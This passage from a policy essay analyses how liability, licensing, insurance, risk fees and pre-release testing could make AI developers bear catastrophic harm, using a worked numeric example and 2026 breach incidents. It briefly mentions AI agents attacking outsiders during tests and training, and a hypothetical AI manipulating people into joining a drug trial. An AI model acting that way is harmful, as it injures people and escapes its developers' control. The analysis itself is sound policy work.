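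But OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. A company that wanted to avoid all regulation wouldn't say that, though a company might prefer a rule that also binds its competitors over reporting its own incidents alone. Bonta accuses OpenAI of giving his investigators little beyond blog posts, public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, OpenAI's conduct fits a company that expects a lawsuit better than one trying to calm a regulator.

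There is some evidence that Anthropic is concerned for others. Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that Anthropic estimates the customers it cut off in August for breaking its policies brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue between January and September. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, much more than the breaches appear to have cost in damages. Grandhi doesn't connect the decision to the breaches, though, and a developer's policies usually protect its own technology as well as the public.

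OpenAI's treatment of the Medicare breach is evidence on the other side. Warning the Australian government would have cost the company almost nothing, but it took about a month to do so. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company has since apologized to members of the Australian parliament and described new controls. The prime minister had already publicly rebuked it by then.

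Thezvi thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development unless its competitors do too. Companies selling shares often sound more commercial than they are, so the prospectus doesn't prove that Anthropic's founders don't care about safety. They will also control most shareholder votes, which gives them some freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

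Concern for strangers probably played some part in both companies' decisions. But even without it, the companies would have had good reasons to do most of what they did, so their decisions are weak evidence of how they would behave if only strangers were at risk.

They are even weaker evidence about catastrophes. A firm that gives up $100 million a month after a breach that did perhaps $50 million of harm could still take far too little care to prevent a $5,000 billion accident, like the firm in the worked example. The companies were also reacting to a visible warning, and an accident that starts a pandemic might come without one.

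### How to tell these motives apart

The California case could produce the most direct evidence if the court makes OpenAI hand over internal documents from July to September. Those documents might show whether managers talked about clients, regulators or victims when they decided to stop training, and whether they considered stopping before outsiders knew about the attack.

The 50 or so incidents that OpenAI hasn't made public would be especially useful evidence because fear of publicity can't explain how the company handled them at the time. If it warned the victims promptly and changed its tests after the early incidents, concern for others would be a much better explanation. If it changed little until Hugging Face complained, fear of how customers or governments would react looks more likely.

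Australia's plan to make incident reporting compulsory could allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic currently decide for themselves whether to report an incident. Once the rule takes effect, researchers could compare how quickly each company warns victims in Australia and in countries with no such rule. If warnings became faster only in Australia, the law would be the likely reason. Equally fast warnings everywhere would be harder to interpret, because a company might use one procedure worldwide for convenience.

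Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so researchers will be able to measure how its market value changes after the next breach it discloses. They could subtract the expected legal costs from any fall, as they did with the polluters. They could learn even more from a breach that clearly didn't endanger paying customers. If the shares hardly moved and Anthropic still stopped work for a month, fear of losing customers would be a poor explanation for the pause.

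## Choose rules that put outside losses on the firm

No penalty after a catastrophe can take more from a firm's owners than they have. In the worked example, owners who expect to lose all of their $500 billion still leave the risk of a $5,000 billion accident at ten times the efficient level. To lower the risk further, a government has to charge or restrain the firm before an accident, or give someone else with money a reason to prevent it.

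The table compares the possible rules for the firm with $100 billion of other assets and $400 billion of franchise value. In this example, an accident would hurt only strangers, no customers would leave, and courts would make the firm pay 1 percent of the harm. The owners have $50 billion at stake, so they spend nothing on care and leave a 2 percent risk. The table shows the result of each rule if it works as intended. The "effective stake" is the loss that would lead owners to take as much care as they would under the rule.

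| Rule | Effective stake | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None of the rules below | $50 billion | 2% |
| Strict liability for all the harm | $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Loss of the firm's license | $450 billion | 0.44% |
| Strict liability, with rivals paying what the firm can't | $500 billion to $2,500 billion | 0.4% to 0.08% |
| Strict liability and damages for near misses | $5,000 billion | 0.04% |
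| Strict liability and $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $520 billion | 0.385% |
| Strict liability, only for firms worth $1,000 billion or more | At least $1,000 billion | 0.2% or less |
| Strict liability and a government fee for the remaining risk | $5,000 billion | 0.04% |
| A safety standard at the efficient level | Does not depend on the stake | 0.04% |

### Make the firm pay for all the harm

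American courts mostly judge developers by the negligence rule. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains why this leaves a gap in liability. Suppose a developer runs all the usual tests, and a criminal then gets around the model's safeguards and uses the model for a huge scam. The developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and never ask whether the developer should have released the model at all.

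Strict liability would make the developer count that danger too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, proposes this in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to adopt. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, or shift it to customers by contract. Someone who released a model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

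In the example, this makes the firm bear as much of the harm as it can pay for, instead of 1 percent. The risk falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, and the expected harm to strangers falls from $100 billion to $20 billion.

Victims would still have to show that the model caused their loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of someone whose bank password is stolen with an AI system's help and who never learns that AI was involved. If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, the owners' average loss would be $50 billion again, and the owners would go back to spending nothing. Judges also sometimes limit damages they consider enormous, and a final judgment can take decades.

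Strict liability therefore depends on good records of how people use each model. Two signs of failure would be lawsuits that fall through because nobody can tell which model an attacker used, and developers keeping their logs for less time once the law passed.

### Take away the license

A government could also require developers to have a license and revoke it after serious harm to strangers. The franchise would then work like a bond, money a firm forfeits if it breaks a promise. In the example, the accident would cost the owners $400 billion of franchise value as well as $50 billion in damages. This would have nearly the same effect as full strict liability, without the regulator having to price each victim's loss.

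But closing the firm destroys profits that could have paid the victims, who could then claim at most the $100 billion of other assets. A better version would cancel the owners' shares, sell the business to new owners and give the victims the proceeds. The sale would raise up to $500 billion if the franchise survived it intact.

The threat works only if the owners believe it. A regulator will hesitate to close a company that hospitals and government agencies rely on, so the firm must be valuable to its owners but easy for everyone else to replace. Regulators may also be reluctant to use such a severe penalty on any firm. If a developer had several serious accidents and received only warnings, its competitors would reasonably conclude that their own licenses were safe. A shorter suspension, such as a year without new releases, would cost the owners less, but they might find the threat easier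 to believe.

### Make rivals pay what the firm can't

Friedman proposes copying the funds through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails. If a developer couldn't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He hopes they would then inspect one another, share safety tools and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large law firms have done.

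Suppose five developers each have $500 billion to lose. If one has a $5,000 billion accident, the other four owe the remaining $4,500 billion, or $1,125 billion each, so all five go bankrupt. Victims get at most half of what they lost. If the developers could monitor one another perfectly, they would behave like a single owner with $2,500 billion at stake and reduce the risk at each developer to 0.08 percent. If they couldn't monitor one another, each would leave its risk at 0.4 percent, as before.

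Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the responsible firm use up its own money before anyone else pays. But he would consider exceptions, for instance if the firm were close to a major safety breakthrough. He also discusses making rivals pay once the bill reached a certain percentage of what the firm could afford. If that percentage were 50, the owners in the example would lose only $250 billion and would leave a 0.8 percent risk unless their rivals stopped them.

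His formula for dividing the bill is another weakness. It could use computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure a developer's size better than its caution, so a company that doubled its safety testing might owe as much as before.

The larger problem is that a bill big enough to bankrupt the whole industry would also give the government a strong reason to rescue it. The nuclear industry's experience is discouraging too. Reactor owners agreed to share large bills before Three Mile Island but policed one another seriously only after the accident. The rule would not be working if developers lobbied for a federal guarantee and never asked to see one another's test results.

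### Charge for near misses

Weil proposes collecting some of the money before the catastrophe. If a small accident suggests that something much worse could have happened, the developer would pay punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost. He imagines an AI system that has trouble recruiting volunteers for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining, some of whom suffer terrible side effects. Compensation would cover their injuries, but the manipulation also suggests that the developer released a system it couldn't control.

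In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil considers a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. The developer would owe about $81 billion, spread over the accidents small enough for a court to handle.

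In the worked example, strict liability already covers $500 billion of the harm, which leaves $4,500 billion uncovered. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, a court would add $4.5 billion to the damages for each near miss. If the same precautions prevent both near misses and catastrophes, the owners now gain as much from care as society does. They spend the efficient $7.8 billion on precautions, leave a 0.04 percent risk of catastrophe and expect to pay about $1.8 billion for near misses.

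This depends on near misses being common, as Weil acknowledges. If there were only ten for every catastrophe, the firm would have to pay $450 billion for each near miss, nearly everything its owners have, even though the accident might have hurt only a few people. Weil thinks governments may need to approve models in advance if near misses turn out to be rare. Near misses that lead to lawsuits could be very rare for pandemics, because when a model gives dangerous advice to someone who never acts on it, there is no victim who could sue.

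American law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation. If a break-in did $50 million of harm, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million, a tenth of what the example requires.

Large awards for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide incidents or not look for them. The agent breaches of 2026 plausibly count as near misses, and at $4.5 billion each, the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to California would have cost it at least $360 billion. The rule would therefore need compulsory reporting, with a heavy penalty for concealment. If developers reported far fewer incidents after the first large award while outside researchers kept finding as many as before, the developers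 would probably be concealing them.

### Require insurance or a minimum amount of money

Trout has argued for compulsory insurance since *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), where he treats it as an addition to regulation rather than a replacement. He compares two ways to design it in his 2025 article.

Trout would require a few large developers to buy a lot of cover for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally from a single specialist insurer that they owned together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned by itself, since the premiums would stay within the company. He warns against a design that would apply to many companies and many kinds of harm, but require only about $100 million of cover, allow plenty of exclusions and accept almost any insurer. Under that design, insurers would compete for customers by cutting prices, and nobody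 would have much reason to study the worst dangers.

Trout wants a single insurer because competition weakens an insurer's reason to invest in safety. An insurer that pays for research to make its clients safer may lose them to a cheaper competitor once their risk has fallen. But under a negligence rule, a single insurer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts compare a firm's conduct with common practice. He therefore thinks compulsory insurance works best with strict liability.

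In the example, $20 billion of insurance hardly changes what the owners stand to lose. An insurer could do more good by correcting their beliefs about the risk. If an inspector convinced over-optimistic owners that the initial risk was 2 percent rather than 0.2 percent, they would start spending on care and cut the risk to 0.4 percent. The sign of failure would be premiums that depend on a client's revenue and barely change when its safety improves, as already happens in cyber insurance.

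A simpler rule would require a developer to have a minimum amount of money. Shavell finds that this can help by keeping out people with so little to lose that they would take very little care. In his model, the requirement doesn't make anyone who meets it more careful, though a real firm might raise more capital to qualify. It also keeps out some people whose activity would have been worthwhile. Shavell shows that the best minimum is therefore always below the full harm, because people who can pay for almost all the harm already have nearly the right incentives.

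He also finds that compulsory insurance works better than an asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their clients are. If they can't, the asset requirement may work better because it doesn't weaken anyone's reason to be careful.

Whether AI developers could pass an asset test depends heavily on which assets count. At their November valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would both pass a $1 trillion test based on market value, but they would almost certainly fail one based on assets a court could seize. Victims would be better compensated under the second test, but only the largest technology companies could pass it, if any could. Neither test would work if owners could pass it and then borrow against the company and pay themselves the proceeds, as New York's taxi owners did with their medallions.

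### Charge a fee for the risk itself

A government can also charge for a danger that no insurer could cover. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and set each developer's fee according to the risk. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because it would involve fewer lawsuits and make it clearer to developers which dangers to reduce. The government would use the fees to support safety research.

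In the example, the fee would be the probability of an accident multiplied by the $4,500 billion that the owners couldn't pay. At a 0.4 percent risk, the firm would owe $18 billion. Spending another $4.6 billion on care would cut the risk to 0.04 percent and the fee to $1.8 billion, so the firm would choose the efficient level of care.

A fee also helps if the developer is too optimistic. Suppose the owners could pay all $5,000 billion in damages but thought the risk was a tenth of its true size. They would spend $3.2 billion on care and leave a 0.4 percent risk. If the government judged the risk correctly and charged them the fee, they would leave a risk of about 0.044 percent, because most of what they paid would depend on the government's estimate instead of their own.

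But the government may be wrong as well. If it also underestimated the risk tenfold, while the owners judged it correctly, the owners would leave a risk of about 0.21 percent. If it couldn't measure the risk and charged every developer the same rate for computing power, developers would run fewer risky projects but take no more care on each one. A sign of this failure would be that a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size paid the same fee.

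*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that private companies cover the first layers of loss and the government cover the rest. It argues that a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return. Government tests of whether a model helps people make weapons could also help insurers set more accurate prices. Weil objects to copying the nuclear system because a limit on liability helps compensate victims but does little to prevent catastrophes. A risk-based fee could answer much of this objection, but only if it also covered harm above the limit.

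### Test models before releasing them

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) use a mathematical model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* to ask whether testing can make up for limited liability. A developer chooses how novel to make its system, and greater novelty makes the harm more uncertain. The developer suffers from that harm like everyone else but ignores the harm to others. In a population of 99 households, an unregulated developer would release a system up to 100 times as harmful as society should accept.

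In the model, the developer then pays for the harm, up to the amount of its revenue. Suppose a system would earn $10 billion. If the developer knows the system will do $3 billion of harm, it releases the system and keeps $7 billion after paying for the harm. If it knows the harm will be $50 billion, it would lose all its revenue by releasing the system, so it has no reason to go ahead. Both decisions are right, even though the developer could not have paid the $50 billion.

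Limited liability causes trouble when nobody yet knows how large the harm will be. Suppose an untested release has a 90 percent chance of causing no harm and a 10 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, so society would be better off without the release. But the developer would keep $9 billion on average, so it goes ahead.

A compulsory trial on a small number of users would reveal the harm first, and liability would then lead the developer to the right decision. The main drawback is that harmless systems would reach the public later. In the January 2024 revision of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that combining the trial with liability comes close to the best possible result if testing is cheap. They also see an advantage in developers not needing a regulator's permission to release anything.

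Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have since changed their recommendation. In a version from May 2026 that hasn't been peer-reviewed, they assume that tests leave some uncertainty and that developers may be more optimistic than the regulator. After a test, a developer that can't pay for the worst outcomes may still release a system that society should reject. They now want the regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial, how many users may take part and whether to approve it afterwards. Taxes work less well in this model because the regulator can't see what each developer believes and so can't set a tax rate that leads all of them to test the right amount.

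The newer version seems more realistic, since a small trial is unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-thousand danger. But it doesn't fully cover what happened in 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders during tests and training. The regulator would have to check how developers contain their experiments as well as what they sell.

Requiring approval works on owners who have too little to lose, because they must take care before they can earn anything. Suppose a project in the worked example would earn $15 billion, and the regulator won't allow it without $7.8 billion of care. Owners with $500 billion at stake would comply, because the care and the remaining risk together cost them $8 billion. But they would also start a project that earned only $9 billion, even though its full cost to society, including the harm to strangers, is $9.8 billion. If nobody else benefits, society loses $0.8 billion. A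 fee for the remaining risk would correct this.

The regulator has to know which precautions work. Weil doubts that anyone can yet write rules that would make advanced AI safe, and prefers liability because it makes the developers' own experts look for precautions that work. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, but they want both. Courts can respond to dangers the rules missed, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. If a regulator approved every model and some later did what its tests were supposed to rule out, its approval would be very weak evidence that a model is safe.

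### What developers could owe in December 2026

The maximum fine under the European Union's AI Act is small next to the sums in these examples. For companies that provide general-purpose models, it is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's reported run rate of about $50 billion, 3 percent is $1.5 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue implies a maximum of about $2 billion. An actual fine would probably be lower, since the law uses the previous year's revenue and both companies have grown quickly.

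A firm with $50 billion at stake still spends nothing on care if an accident would also bring a $1.5 billion fine. With $250 billion at stake, the fine would lower the remaining risk only from 0.8 percent to 0.795 percent. Regulators can also impose the fine without waiting for an accident. But if a firm saves $4.6 billion by taking too little care, even a certain fine of $1.5 billion won't change its decision.

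The European Commission can also tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This could matter much more than the fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the example firm's franchise value, exclusion from that market would cost the owners $80 billion.

State penalties in the United States are smaller still. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earns in about ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. They add almost nothing to the owners' stake directly, but the reports could help victims and regulators trace harm to the developer responsible.

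The EU also revised its product liability law in 2024 and gave member countries until December 9, 2026, to apply it. Under the revised law, people harmed by defective software, including AI, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective, and only individuals can claim, so the law wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position.

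In 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a bill to apply product liability to AI systems. But the same year, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one to protect developers from some lawsuits over AI that professionals use, provided the developers published certain technical information.

### When liability could stop useful work

Dean Ball argues against broad liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He points out that American law has limited liability for many important new technologies, including Covid vaccines and rocket launches. Software makers have also largely escaped liability, and he thinks lawsuits could end the rapid progress this allowed. He also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme and unlikely losses.

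The economic argument for his concern is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their work, just as they don't bear all the harm. If a laboratory uses a model to find a cheap treatment, patients may gain far more than the laboratory paid the developer, and other companies may copy the method without paying. Weil replies that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. This is right if they receive most of the benefits, but not if most go to patients and competitors.

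Suppose a project in the worked example would earn the developer $9 billion and bring other people $15 billion of benefits, for a total of $24 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its costs for care and expected damages would be $9.8 billion, so it would cancel the project. Society would lose a net benefit of $14.2 billion.

Excusing the developer from liability for most of the harm would save the project, but if the developer stood to lose $500 billion, it would take too little care, and society would gain only $0.8 billion. Under a safety standard, society would gain the full $14.2 billion. The developer would still go ahead, because meeting the standard would cost it $8 billion in total, less than it would earn. A government could get the same result by keeping full liability and paying the developer $1 billion for the project's benefits to others.

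This suggests that governments should pay for valuable research or set a clear standard, rather than excuse developers for harming strangers. Ball is open to a standard, and one of his compromises would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed the industry's best practices. That could work if the practices were good enough, but if they fell behind the technology, a developer who followed them would owe nothing for harm the standard failed to address.

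Ball's more unusual idea is to replace many lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate between developers and business customers. The contracts could promise to pay injured bystanders, and governments could set minimum terms. But the bystanders would not take part in the negotiations, and Ball accepts that the system would probably not deal with catastrophes. He suggests handling those with collective insurance like the nuclear industry's or with a narrow technical standard.

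### What monopoly profits would still add

If a government charged the right fee for all the harm that the owners couldn't pay for, protecting their monopoly profits would not make the firm any safer. Suppose the example firm's franchise doubled to $800 billion. The owners would have $900 billion at stake instead of $500 billion, and the fee would cover $4,100 billion of harm instead of $4,500 billion. The total would still be $5,000 billion, so the owners would take the same care.

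If strict liability were the only rule, the larger franchise would reduce the remaining risk from 0.4 to about 0.22 percent, and the expected harm to strangers from $20 billion to about $11 billion. But at a 10 percent discount rate, another $400 billion of franchise value requires $40 billion of extra profit every year, mostly from customers. Those payments are largely a transfer from customers to owners, though high prices would also stop some people from using the models. A safety standard at the efficient level would prevent $18 billion of expected harm, twice as much as the larger franchise would, for a one-time cost of $4.6 billion.

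Monopoly profits would also help somewhat if the government charged too little. With a fee a tenth of the right size, doubling the franchise's value would reduce the remaining risk from about 0.21 to 0.15 percent. The government could get the same effect by making the owners deposit $400 billion of new money that they would lose after an accident. The deposit could earn interest, and customers wouldn't have to pay monopoly prices to create it. Raising that much would be very hard for most developers, so in practice the deposit might have to be much smaller.

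A monopoly would also make the threat to revoke a license less believable, because the owners would know that customers had no other developer to turn to. The same lack of alternatives makes a government rescue more likely.
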